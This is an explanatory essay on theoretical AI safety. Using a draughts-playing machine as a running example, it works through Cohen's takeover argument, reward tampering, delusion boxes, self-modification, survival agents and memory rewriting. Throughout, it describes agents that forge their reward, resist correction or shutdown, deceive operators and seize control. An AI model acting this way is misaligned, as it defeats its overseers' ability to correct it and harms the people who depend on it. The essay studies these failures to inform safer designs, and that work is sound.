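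In Cohen's example, the number on the box is exactly right, which removes the more familiar worry that the designers have measured the wrong thing. The trouble comes from the equipment that delivers the number. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies the more familiar problem, in which agents maximise a proxy for the true reward. The proxy and the true reward are both functions from outcomes to numbers, and the harm results from the difference between them.

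The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records, which is closer to the agent's own computation. Both models fit the past equally well because nothing has yet come between the box and the camera. From there, Cohen's argument depends on six assumptions.

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people would.
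2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not start out finding the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. A test between the two models costs little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some course of action would probably give it lasting control over its reward, against any opposition.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent usually beats a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win.

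An agent that meets assumptions 1 to 4 runs the test, perhaps by holding a sheet of paper with another number on it in front of the lens. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model and tries to maximise the number the camera reads. People would object and switch it off, but if assumptions 5 and 6 also hold, the agent foresees this and prevents it.

Cohen expects the agent to do much more than keep people away from a switch. The sum of rewards includes no penalty for using energy, so the agent would use whatever energy it could get to cut its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. People need some of that energy to grow food, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives this competition for energy as the paper's main conclusion. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen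 and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

### Three readings of a won game

Suppose the draughts machine's owners replace the referee with a scoring program. The program examines each picture from the camera, and when it recognises a win by the machine, it writes a 1 into a register, a small memory cell from which the machine takes its reward. The register holds the symbol just before the symbol reaches the input tape, so the register is part of the environment and AIXI can have hypotheses about it.

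After 200 games, at least three readings fit every reward the machine has received, so their relative weights have not changed since the start. The weights below are invented.

| The reward is 1 when | Weight | After an ordinary win | With a photograph of a won position under the camera | With the register forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the game is won | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the camera shows a win | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
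| the register reads 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine wins 60 per cent of its games. It has just lost one, and 99 remain. If it keeps playing normally, its expected total is 99 × 0.6 = 59.4 more rewards. It could instead slide a photograph of a won position under the camera before anybody clears the board. With probability 0.9 it receives nothing for this and plays on, with the same expected total of 59.4. With probability 0.1 it receives a reward of 1 and can repeat the trick in every remaining game, for a total of 100.

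0.9 × 59.4 + 0.1 × 100 = 63.46

The experiment is worth 4.06 rewards to the machine, even though the machine assigns a 90 per cent probability to the experiment failing. The machine loses no reward by trying it, because the game was already lost. If the machine had to give up a game that it might have won, the experiment would still be worth 3.46 rewards.

On the table as described, the photograph works, so the weight of "the game is won" drops to zero and the other two readings now have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. No experiment could reduce the weight of "the register reads 1" to zero, because every reward the machine receives comes from the register.

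The machine may never test which of the two remaining readings is right. Both predict a 1 for the photograph, so forcing the register would risk a certain reward for no gain. But suppose glare spoils the photograph one time in twenty. Over 99 games, the photograph then yields an expected reward of 94.05. Using one of those games to try the register yields 0.8 × 98 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 99 = 94.28, so the machine tries it. The gain is small, but it shows how a slightly unreliable forgery can lead the agent further along the chain towards its own processor.

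All these figures assume that the owners let the machine carry on. If they would switch it off after k games with the photograph, the forgery earns k and honest play earns 59.4, so the forgery must last at least 60 games to earn more. A machine that expects to be discovered sooner, and cannot prevent it, does better by playing draughts.

### What the symbol refers to

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* treats the agent's goal as fixed, because the agent always maximises reward, but also as flexible, because the definition doesn't specify what causes reward. The same definition can therefore cover draughts, chess and everything else, but it also allows all three readings. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning, a distinction it takes from linguistics and logic. Here the form is a 1 in a register, and the readings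 are competing accounts of what the 1 means.

One way to choose is to ask what the machine is for. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that makers and users impose an artefact's ends on it, much as a bed's purpose comes from them and not from the wood. By that standard the task is to win games. Behaviour is less decisive. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, notes that measures of goal-directedness can show that an agent acts as if it were maximising some objective, but not that the objective is the agent's own. The 200 games support all three equally.

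AIXI's formula adds up reward symbols from an input tape, and those symbols don't refer to anything else. In a physical machine, the closest equivalent of the tape is the register that records the reward. A machine that acts on the formula will therefore maximize the value in the register, even when doing so doesn't accomplish the task. Its owners built it to do the task, but that purpose isn't part of the calculation.

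The register is also only a provisional answer, because a wire leads from it to the processor, and "the wire carries a 1" is a fourth reading that fits the same games. More readings follow further inwards until they reach the processor's own circuits, which AIXI's hypotheses leave out.

The owners are not safe just because the machine settles on "the game is won". Clark cites the standard AI textbook's example of a chess machine that hypnotises or blackmails its opponent, behaviour that follows logically from making winning its only objective. Cohen's magic box avoids this problem because its number is defined to include everything that matters.

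### Drawing the reward function as part of the world

Everitt and colleagues consider the same equipment from the designer's point of view. They use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

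An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. So it can have a reason to control something only if, in a causal diagram, that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to a reward. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive. For example, a scoring program that already gives everything the maximum score can lie on a path, but the agent has no reason to change it.

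For the draughts machine, the paths look like this. "Picture" and "reward" are the same two nodes in every line.

```
action → board            → picture → reward
action → camera's view    → picture → reward
action → scoring program            → reward
```

The owners want the machine to earn its reward through the board. If it rewrites the scoring program, it tampers with the reward function. If it holds a photograph under the camera, it tampers with the function's input, and the program correctly scores an image that doesn't show the real board. Everitt and colleagues point out that tampering with the reward function can't be identified from the mathematics alone. Someone has to say which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which changes to it are legitimate.

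The remedy for this kind of tampering goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed theoretical machines that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts what will happen under each plan, then scores those predictions with the reward function it has now. At step k, a standard agent and an agent of this kind maximise different sums:

standard: Σ R(picture at t; program at t)

current reward function: Σ R(picture at t; program at k)

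Both sums run over the future steps t. The next table applies them to three plans for ten games. Rewriting the program takes one game, and afterwards the program always writes a 1.

| Plan | Standard agent | Agent that plans with its current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Play ten games | 6 | 6 |
| Rewrite the scoring program, then play nine games | 9 | 5.4 |
| Show the photograph ten times | 10 | 10 |

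Rewriting the program no longer adds to the plan's value, because the present program does the scoring. The diagram no longer has an arrow from the later scoring program to the reward, but it still has the path through the camera's view. The present program would accept the photograph just as the later one would.

An agent that plans this way therefore ends up with the goal "the camera shows a win". It uses the scoring program directly, so it doesn't need to infer from past rewards where they come from. It also gains nothing by forcing the register, since that changes neither the picture nor the program's score for it.

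Hibbard proposes dealing with the photograph by basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the board. Another approach is to score the whole history. Legal moves cannot produce a winning position a moment after a loss, so a scoring program that stored the earlier pictures could reject such a position. Everitt and colleagues argue that if some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, there is a function of the history that rewards only that policy. They admit this has little practical use, because a designer who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

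### Protecting the program or allowing corrections

The figure of 5.4 depends on the machine still trying to win after it has rewritten the program. But the new program rewards every outcome, so the machine would then have no reason to try. An agent that accounts for this values the plan below 5.4, and it has a reason to protect its scoring program, including from owners who want to correct a mistake. An agent of another design ignores this effect and plans as though its present program will guide all its later moves.

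Everitt and colleagues compare the two designs in a grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function favours rocks by mistake. This mistake is corrected if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward settings for rocks and diamonds.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Standard | Switches both settings to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
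| Plans with its current function and allows for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Plans with its current function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |

The better design depends on whether the designer worries more about accidents to the reward function or about being unable to correct it. The result for the agent that ignores later changes also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that it score states of the world and not its own settings. If other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might change the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

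Unlike an agent that ignores later changes, a third design prepares for them. It predicts which reward function its owners would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, then maximises that function. The agent's real behaviour cannot alter the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating the owners. But it may disregard a real correction that the owners would not have made under the harmless policy.

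### Objections to Cohen's assumptions

Many learning systems improve by trial and error without modeling where their reward comes from. (Whether trained networks pursue reward at all is disputed.) Cohen argues that trial and error is too slow for an agent that meets one unfamiliar task after another. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each game in a series of new video games has to use the first few to work out what earns points.

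A theorem in *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, supports part of this reply. It shows that any agent able to generalise to goals with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. But the proof gives the agent its goals as logical formulas, in a finite environment with fixed rules and the reward removed. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a model of the board and the camera, but no reason to expect competing hypotheses about what the goal is.

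*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* describes a related theorem by Richens and Everitt that comes closer. Under this theorem, an agent that copes well with many kinds of interference must have learned the causes of whatever its utility depends on. If the draughts machine's utility is the register, those causes include the camera. But this theorem also takes the choice of utility as given.

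The assumption about starting weights fails more easily. Cohen accepts that it probably fails for a chess program in a closed simulation, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. If the longer hypothesis needs 20 extra bits, it starts with about a millionth of the simpler one's weight. The experiment with the photograph would then be worth about 0.00004 of a reward, and even a very small risk would outweigh it. Cohen replies that an agent with useful work to do in the world must model cameras and computers anyway, so a hypothesis that mentions them needs few extra bits. This seems right for the draughts machine, which needs the camera to guide its arm.

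One of Cohen's interviewers suggested that engineers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that such rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the engineers would need some way to mark those rewards as wrong, such as a button. A slightly longer version of the proximal model would then still fit the training data: "what the camera sees, unless the button is pressed". He thought that enough such complications might make the proximal model too unlikely for the agent to consider, and said he would like researchers to look into it.

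The agent could also ask which reading is intended. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent has two candidate reward functions, one for reaching a coin and one for moving to the right. It shows a person images that illustrate the difference, and one bit of feedback is enough to choose between them. The draughts machine's owners could likewise tell it that photographs don't count, which would help if the machine already takes their answers to be about draughts. But the answers also arrive through a device, and every answer they could give fits the hypothesis that the task is whatever produces a yes on the answer line.

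Cohen finds the same ambiguity in agents that infer their goals from human behaviour. Such an agent might conclude that the purpose of people's actions was to have human-like actions recorded in its memory, though he thinks it would more likely dismiss that idea from the start.

Assumption 4 fails if the agent cares only about the near future. With two games left, giving one up to try the photograph lowers the draughts machine's expected reward from 1.2 to 0.74. But trying it after a lost game still sacrifices no reward, so a short horizon protects the owners mainly by leaving the machine no time to secure the device. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world if it cares only about the next hour. He warns that if a clock marks the end of the hour, the designers should ask how long the agent would need to break the clock.

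He has also proposed shutting the agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only display text, and it values only the rewards it receives before the operator opens the door. It might deceive the operator to get those rewards, but it would have no reason to influence anything outside. He intends this design to make assumption 5 false.

Cohen and Hutter designed another agent to break assumption 2. It judges each plan by the least favourable of its plausible models and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. A draughts machine of this kind with 100 games left would choose ordinary play, because that is worth 60, while giving up one game for the photograph is worth 59.4 in the worst case.

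The assumptions about control have the least support. A draughts machine whose arm reaches only the edge of the table would probably not satisfy assumption 5, and Cohen argues only that a sufficiently advanced agent would be likely to find a way to take control if one existed. When his interviewers suggested that other advanced agents could stand guard, he replied that a more capable agent could offer to secure the guards' rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. That reply applies only to guards that also maximise a reward they can seize, not to guards that imitate people, which Cohen considers safe.

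One interviewer asked why the agent would go to so much trouble when it could rewrite its own memory to show the maximum reward. Cohen said that an agent that did only this would expect people to shut it down, so it would have to secure the computer as well. Cohen also said that once the agent's reward was almost certain, breaking into its own computer would risk its ability to act. The second answer assumes that the agent can foresee damage to its own computation, but AIXI's hypotheses cannot describe such damage.

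## Agents whose code and memory the environment can rewrite

An agent can foresee damage to itself only if its model of the world includes some part of itself that can break. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) began by storing the agent's program in the environment. The environment could read the program but not write to it, and the agent could replace it with another.

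For the draughts machine, the program would be a file on a disk in the cabinet, which the referee can open and read. The processor is still outside the environment. It is infinitely fast and runs whatever program the file contains. In each cycle, it uses the program and the history to compute an action, which now includes the program for the next cycle.

AIXI's recursion assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. Ring and Orseau replace this maximum with the action that the stored program would choose:

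V(h a) = Σ over o of ρ(o | h a) · [ u(h a o) + V(h a o a′) ], with a′ = c(h a o)

Here c is the program in the file after the step, which the agent reads as part of the observation o. The full formula also weights future steps. If c is a program that always advances, the agent predicts that the machine will advance at every later step, however bad the position. Unlike AIXI, an agent that plans this way can represent a change to its own code.

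### The Simpleton Gambit

An environment that can read the agent's program can also reward the agent for adopting a particular one. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry describes a thought experiment that Orseau and Ring call by that name. In it, the agent can get more reward than it could in any other way by changing itself so that it can only ever take one default action.

Suppose ten steps remain and the draughts machine receives a reward of 0.5 per step. The referee offers 1 per step as long as the disk holds a program that only advances. Playing on yields a total reward of 5 and accepting yields 10, so a reward-seeking machine accepts. If the referee might be lying and would then give no reward, the machine accepts when it puts the chance of an honest offer above one half. It cannot undo accepting a false offer, because the new program never writes another one.

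Orseau and Ring used the simpleton gambit to ask whether reward-seeking, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents would change themselves to their own detriment. The definitions of these agents suggest that each could be induced to do so. The goal-seeking agent can score only once, so it loses nothing by becoming a simpleton if that makes the goal certain. The prediction-seeking agent could accept the change in return for an endless series of identical pictures, which are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to tempt, because the offer has to include information it couldn't get on its own, such as the contents of a library that the environment reveals only to simpletons.

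The trade is a loss only from the designer's point of view. To the reward-seeking agent, the ability to play draughts was worth only the rewards it brought in, and the referee has offered more.

### The survival agent

In the second half of their paper on the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write to the file that holds the agent's code. The agent still proposes its next program, but the environment determines what the file then contains. Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal because they can lose the code that makes them pursue their utility.

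They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step when the file contains its original program and 0 otherwise. This agent would turn down the Simpleton Gambit however large the reward, and it would also turn down a better program, because any difference from the original counts as death.

Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments a survival agent stops exploring, even though knowledge of the world helps it avoid danger. In their example, action 1 is always safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent gives this pattern enough weight, it never tries action 0 again, so it wouldn't find out if the environment then changed completely.

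Suppose action 0 might reveal a shelter that would later protect the program for 20 steps. Trying action 0 means losing one step of survival, so the agent tries it only if it thinks the chance of finding the shelter is above one in 20. Otherwise, it keeps choosing action 1 and learns nothing more about the shelter.

### Why a reward-seeker may protect its code

Ring and Orseau next give the reward-seeking agent a delusion box, with which it can forge its own reward, and a program that the environment can overwrite. They argue that, under three conditions, the optimal agent then behaves exactly like a survival agent.

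1. The file can contain only the original program or one particular simpleton. The simpleton sets the box to output 0, takes the same action for ever and never replaces itself.
2. The agent can forge its reward without losing any information about the world, because the rest of the observation contains everything the inner environment sends.
3. The agent already knows its true environment.

While the original program is in the file, the agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If the environment replaces the program, the simpleton sets the box to 0 and the reward is 0 from then on. So the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is in place, which is the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

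The agent no longer has a reason to do the task. The draughts machine would forge its rewards of 1 and use its moves to keep the referee away from the disk. The second condition matters because a machine that had to blind itself to forge the reward couldn't see the referee approaching.

The reward-seeker's behavior depends on the first condition. If the simpleton set the box to 1 instead of 0, and nobody interfered with it afterwards, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by becoming the simpleton, while the survival agent would still resist. The reward-seeker protects its code only when the replacement would earn less reward, so the same kind of agent can give up its code for reward in the Simpleton Gambit and defend it here. Ring and Orseau say that the result has a more general meaning and that learning agents should come to behave similarly. That is plausible where most changes to a program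 would make it worse at collecting reward, but their argument does not establish it.

The other agents find it harder to use the box and survive. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its real observations with forged ones, so it can't watch for threats while using the box. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue its goal honestly or to use the box only after making itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma" because it needs information about the world to live longer, but gathering it means making prediction errors.

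The knowledge-seeking agent must stay intact to go on choosing informative actions, so it also tries to survive. But it doesn't become a survival agent, because staying intact doesn't benefit it if it learns nothing new.

### Three ways to value a future self

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still wants to. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument holds. In their model, each action consists of an ordinary action and a choice of the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. Only the agent can modify itself, and it can make any such change at any time.

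Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so an agent that plays differently after 200 games can still be following the policy it started with.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing a plan. Let uₖ and πₖ be the utility function and policy that the agent will have at step k, let π be the policy it has in mind now, and let γ be the discount on later steps. At step t, each agent maximises an expected sum over the future steps k:

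hedonistic: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(history up to k), with actions chosen by π

ignorant: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(history up to k), with actions chosen by π

realistic: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(history up to k), with actions chosen by πₖ

The hedonistic agent evaluates the future with the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep following its present policy. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its changed self would do.

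Suppose the draughts machine has ten games left and its present utility function counts wins. It wins 60 per cent of its games. It could replace the utility function with one that gives every outcome a 1, after which it would play carelessly and win 10 per cent of its games. Or it could lean its arm on the cabinet. That would steady the arm and raise its chance of winning the first game to 65 per cent, but it would also damage the disk, and the damaged program would win 10 per cent of its games. Either change to the program takes effect after the first game. The table leaves out discounting.

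| Plan | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Replace the utility function | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Lean on the cabinet | 6.05 | 6.05 | 1.55 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function because the new function will score all ten games as 1. The ignorant agent leans on the cabinet because it counts the small gain in the first game but none of the losses in the other nine. The realistic agent changes nothing.

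Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. No plan has a higher hedonistic value than switching at once to a utility function that always returns the maximum. Self-modification doesn't change the ignorant value, so an ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, either as a side effect or when breaking a tie between equally valued actions. They note that agents designed on the assumption that their actions can't affect them are typically ignorant. AIXI makes this kind of mistake with the loose memory board.

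"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent were about to install a successor that would respond badly to some possible percept. Because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, the bad response would lower the plan's expected utility. Taking the same action without installing the successor would have higher expected utility, so an optimal policy would have chosen that instead. The successor must therefore act optimally too, and the same argument applies to each policy it installs.

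The theorem allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that speeds up the program without changing its actions. It also allows the successor to act badly after histories that can never occur. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which also holds for ignorant agents.

### What the realistic agent still does

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can make its utility function always return 1 by typing a command in place of a move. A realistic agent would not type the command, because its later self would stop trying to win. But the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this changes the percept that goes into the utility function and not the function itself.

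The theorem also seems to conflict with the Simpleton Gambit, because Everitt and colleagues regard Orseau and Ring's agents as equivalent to realistic ones. They avoid the conflict by assuming that percepts don't depend on the agent's self-modifications. A referee who reads the disk and rewards simpletons breaks this assumption. A realistic agent whose utility is its reward would therefore accept the offer, and accepting would be right by its present utility function. If its utility counted games won on the board, it would refuse, since a machine that only advances wins few games.

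A realistic agent also resists correction, like the agent that avoided its user in the world of rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues add that if its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, the agent would have a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It might also remove any routine that made it explore at random, because random actions usually lower expected utility.

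In their model, the agent knows exactly which actions change it and how. They say the next step is an agent that learns this from experience. The draughts machine would need some way to discover, before it ever leans on the cabinet, that doing so damages the disk.

### When the environment can rewrite the memory

Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) lets the environment rewrite the agent's memory but not its code. At each step, the environment returns the agent's entire memory for the next step. Without tampering, this is the existing record plus the latest action and observation, but the environment can also delete the record or write a different one.

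Orseau and Ring first consider agents that trust their memories. An action that the agent's policy would not have chosen can still reveal that the record was altered. Wyeth's recomputing AIXI likewise compares its recorded actions with its policy to detect a surgeon, but it assumes that the stored percepts are correct. An environment that can change the percepts too can easily avoid detection. For example, it might let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from the record, alter the final remaining observation, and repeat. The agent would have taken every recorded action, yet it loses half of its experience without noticing.

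An agent with a reliable clock would notice the missing steps. The environment would then have to forge a record of the right length, which means predicting what the agent would have done if the forged history had been real. Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can do this indefinitely to reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because both can settle into behaviour that a program can predict. The knowledge-seeking agent never becomes predictable, so they expect the environment to deceive it only a finite number of times. They admit a gap in this last argument, since systematically rewriting a true record might produce a convincing false one.

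Encrypting the memory doesn't solve the problem in general, because the memory is part of the environment, and in some environments the agent can't write to it.

### Why random moves can be best

A writable memory also changes which policies can be optimal. AIXI loses nothing by being deterministic, because its history grows at every step and it never faces the same decision twice. If the environment can restore an old memory, the agent can face the same decision repeatedly, and a deterministic agent will make the same choice each time.

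Orseau and Ring construct an environment that exploits this. In the draughts example, the referee would give the machine a fixed memory, M, and note whether it advances or exchanges. From then on, whenever the machine repeats that move, he restores M and gives a reward of 0. If it makes the other move, he gives a reward of 1 and a different memory.

A deterministic machine always makes the same move when its memory is M. It repeats the first move and receives a reward of 0, then the environment resets its memory to M, and this cycle continues forever. No amount of computing power helps, because the machine has no record of its earlier moves. A machine that tosses a coin for every move makes the other move half the time, so it receives an average reward of 0.5 per step.

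(With k possible actions, the random agent's average is 1 − 1/k. Orseau and Ring give 1/k, which is the same number when k is 2, and their conclusion holds either way.)

They compare this result with game theory, where a player may have to randomise to avoid being predictable. The referee must be unable to alter the source of randomness. Many computers produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a number in memory. A referee who restored the memory would restore that number too, and the machine would repeat its move as a deterministic one does.

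### An agent that doubts its own memory

An agent that knows its memory can be rewritten has to reason from its present memory alone, without knowing what time it is. Orseau and Ring found that this leads to a regress. To choose an action, the agent must predict what its later self will do. But that later self won't know its past, so it will have to consider every earlier state it might have come from, including the present one and the choice the agent is now trying to make.

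They break the regress by treating all possible sequences of past actions as equally likely. The probability of finding memory m is then

ρ*(m) = Σ over q and t of w(q) · (γₜ / Γ) · F(q, t, m)

where w(q) is the prior weight of environment q, γₜ / Γ is the weight given to step t, and F is the fraction of action sequences of length t after which q leaves m in the memory.

Suppose the machine's memory contains ten 1s. One environment writes a 1 at every step whatever the machine does, so F is 1 at step ten. Another copies the machine's actions into the memory. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten binary actions produces ten 1s, so F is 1/1,024. If the two environments started with equal weights, the machine should now assign the first 1,024 times the probability of the second.

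This calculation ignores the agent's knowledge that its own policy chose those actions. A policy that nearly always outputs 1 would make the copying environment a very good explanation. Orseau and Ring present the formula as a precise proposal but suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

### Partially embedded agents

Some agent models fall between AIXI and a fully physical machine because only some of the agent's parts are in the world. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, drew causal diagrams of such agents and found six parts that an agent might tamper with: its reward signal, reward function, observations, the function that produces those observations, its beliefs, and the rule that updates them.

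The kinds of tampering that benefit an agent depend on how it gets its reward. If the reward comes directly from the state of the world, the agent can gain by changing the reward signal or the reward function, but has no reason to tamper with its observations. If the reward depends on its observations, it can also gain by forging them or by changing how its sensors produce them. If the agent is rewarded for its beliefs, as Hibbard's proposal suggests, it can gain in two more ways. A cleaning robot that wants to believe the room is tidy could edit that belief in its memory, or replace its updating rule with one that always reaches that conclusion. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule would have any incentive to make either change.

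Majha and colleagues tested the first four routes in the AIXIjs software, which runs an approximation of AIXI in small grid worlds. The agent looks for a tile that dispenses reward, but a blue tile lets it tamper instead. In the original demonstration, stepping on the blue tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number the software handles safely, about 10¹⁶. They added versions in which the tile rewrites the reward function, replaces what the agent sees with the most rewarding picture, or rewrites the function that produces its observations. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue tile, while weaker planners sometimes missed it.

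The experiments confirm that a planner takes such a shortcut when its model contains one. They provide less evidence about whether an agent would discover the shortcut, because the agent knows the grid's layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location. The search procedure that chooses its moves also runs outside the grid, where no tile can damage it. The experiments did not include tampering with beliefs.

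Majha and colleagues call an agent dualistic if its actions can affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if they can affect any of the other parts as well. They call a partially embedded agent vulnerable to wireheading if its possible policies differ from those of a dualistic agent. This definition is too broad, as they partly concede. It would cover a draughts machine that adjusted its camera to get a sharper picture, because the machine would be changing how it produces observations, even though its owners would probably welcome the change.

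AIXI has been classed as dualistic. In the draughts example, though, the sensors and the scoring program are part of the environment, so the only routes AIXI cannot use are the two that go through its beliefs.

### What the outside executor still hides

In all these models, something outside the world runs the agent's program. In Ring and Orseau's model, a device does this instantly and without error. The device receives the true history along with the program, so an environment that can rewrite all of the agent's code still cannot make it forget an action. In the memory model, the environment can rewrite the agent's record of the past but not its program. Orseau and Ring point out that if both were writable, the agent could no longer check its recorded actions, because an earlier version of it might have chosen them with different code.

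The model can now easily represent an anvil that crushes the disk, because this deletes the program. But if the anvil crushes the processor and leaves the disk intact, the outside device in the model still runs the file, and the machine keeps playing as before. A survival agent's utility depends only on what the file contains, so neither a crushed processor nor a permanent power cut would lower it as long as the disk was untouched.

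Placing the agent outside the world also means that its computation takes no time or resources in the model. A draughts machine modelled this way can't represent its processor overheating or running out of time before the opponent's clock does, and it gains nothing from a faster one. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) therefore distinguishes agents that only share storage with the environment from agents whose computations the environment also performs.

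## Space-time embedded intelligence, where the world computes the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove the outside device that runs the agent's program. They start from two older definitions of a good agent and change them step by step until they reach a formula without actions, observations or rewards.

### From Legg's measure to a program with a budget

The first is Shane Legg's measure, introduced earlier as Legg–Hutter intelligence. It gives a policy π the score

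Υ(π) = Σ over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · (expected total reward of π in ν)

The sum stays finite because it covers only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The measure does not account for how much computation an agent needs, so AIXI gets the highest possible score even though it would never finish calculating a move.

Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, from 1995, starts from a particular computer. A policy is a program for that computer, and in each cycle it runs for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If it has not chosen an action by then, the computer takes a default action and the program continues its calculation in the next cycle. The best program is

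π* = argmax over π in Π^M of Σ over q of p(q) · u(h(π, q))

Here Π^M is the set of programs that computer M can run, p(q) is the probability of environment q, and u is the utility of the history h that the program produces in q. Argmax selects the program with the highest value.

Suppose one draughts program searches twenty moves ahead and would win 95 per cent of its games if it had an hour for each move. With a minute for each move, it usually runs out of time, plays the default move and wins 5 per cent. Another program searches six moves ahead, finishes within the minute and wins 70 per cent. The program with the deeper search scores higher on Legg's measure, while the faster one scores higher on Russell's.

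Orseau and Ring merge the two definitions and let the program rewrite itself. In each cycle, the program receives the latest observation, then outputs an action and the program for the next cycle. It has a limited number of computing steps and l bits of memory. Those bits hold both its code and everything it remembers, so the program can remember the opponent's reply only by writing it into its successor. No algorithm can find the best program of this kind in general, although the best program is computable.

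### Moving the agent's storage into the world

In the merged definition, the environment still receives only the agent's actions. Orseau and Ring move the agent's code and memory into the environment and call the result a space-embedded agent. It combines the writable program of their 2011 models with the writable memory of their other 2012 paper. As in the 2011 models, the agent only proposes its next program.

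The model then needs no separate actions and observations, because the environment can read a draughts move directly from the agent's memory and write the camera's picture there.

A space-embedded agent could predict that its owners will install a better camera or more efficient code next week. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI cannot make such predictions even in principle. Neither can Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will raise its expected utility.

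An environment that can read an agent's code can use it to withhold reward from that agent. Orseau and Ring observe that no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. In the draughts example, the referee could compare the disk with a printout of one program and reward every machine except the one that started with that program.

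In the earlier example of the two switches, which showed that no agent does well everywhere, the agent lost by choosing the wrong switch. Here an agent can make exactly the same moves as a rival and still receive no reward. This cannot happen in AIXI's framework, because only the agent's moves reach the environment. Adding a blank line to the program would not help the machine, because the referee bases its decision on what was on the disk at the start.

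### Moving the computation into the world

A space-embedded agent still relies on an outside device with unlimited speed to run its code. In their last change, Orseau and Ring have the environment run the code as well. The environment's probabilities then cover what the processor does, and the agent's proposal and the environment's response merge into a single step, leaving only a sequence of states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on.

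π* = argmax over π₁ in Π^l of V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ over πₜ₊₁ of ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) · [ γₜ₊₁ · u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | For the draughts machine |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ | The initial program | What the builders put on the disk |
| Π^l | All initial programs of at most l bits | Everything they could have put there |
| πₜ | The state of the agent's part of the world at step t | The contents of the disk and memory at that step |
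| ρ | The probability of each next state, given the states so far | How the processor, the referee and any anvils affect those contents |
| u | The utility of the sequence so far, from 0 to 1 | Whatever the builders want to count |
| γₜ | The weight on step t | How much they care about that step |
| V | The expected weighted utility from here on | The score of a program |

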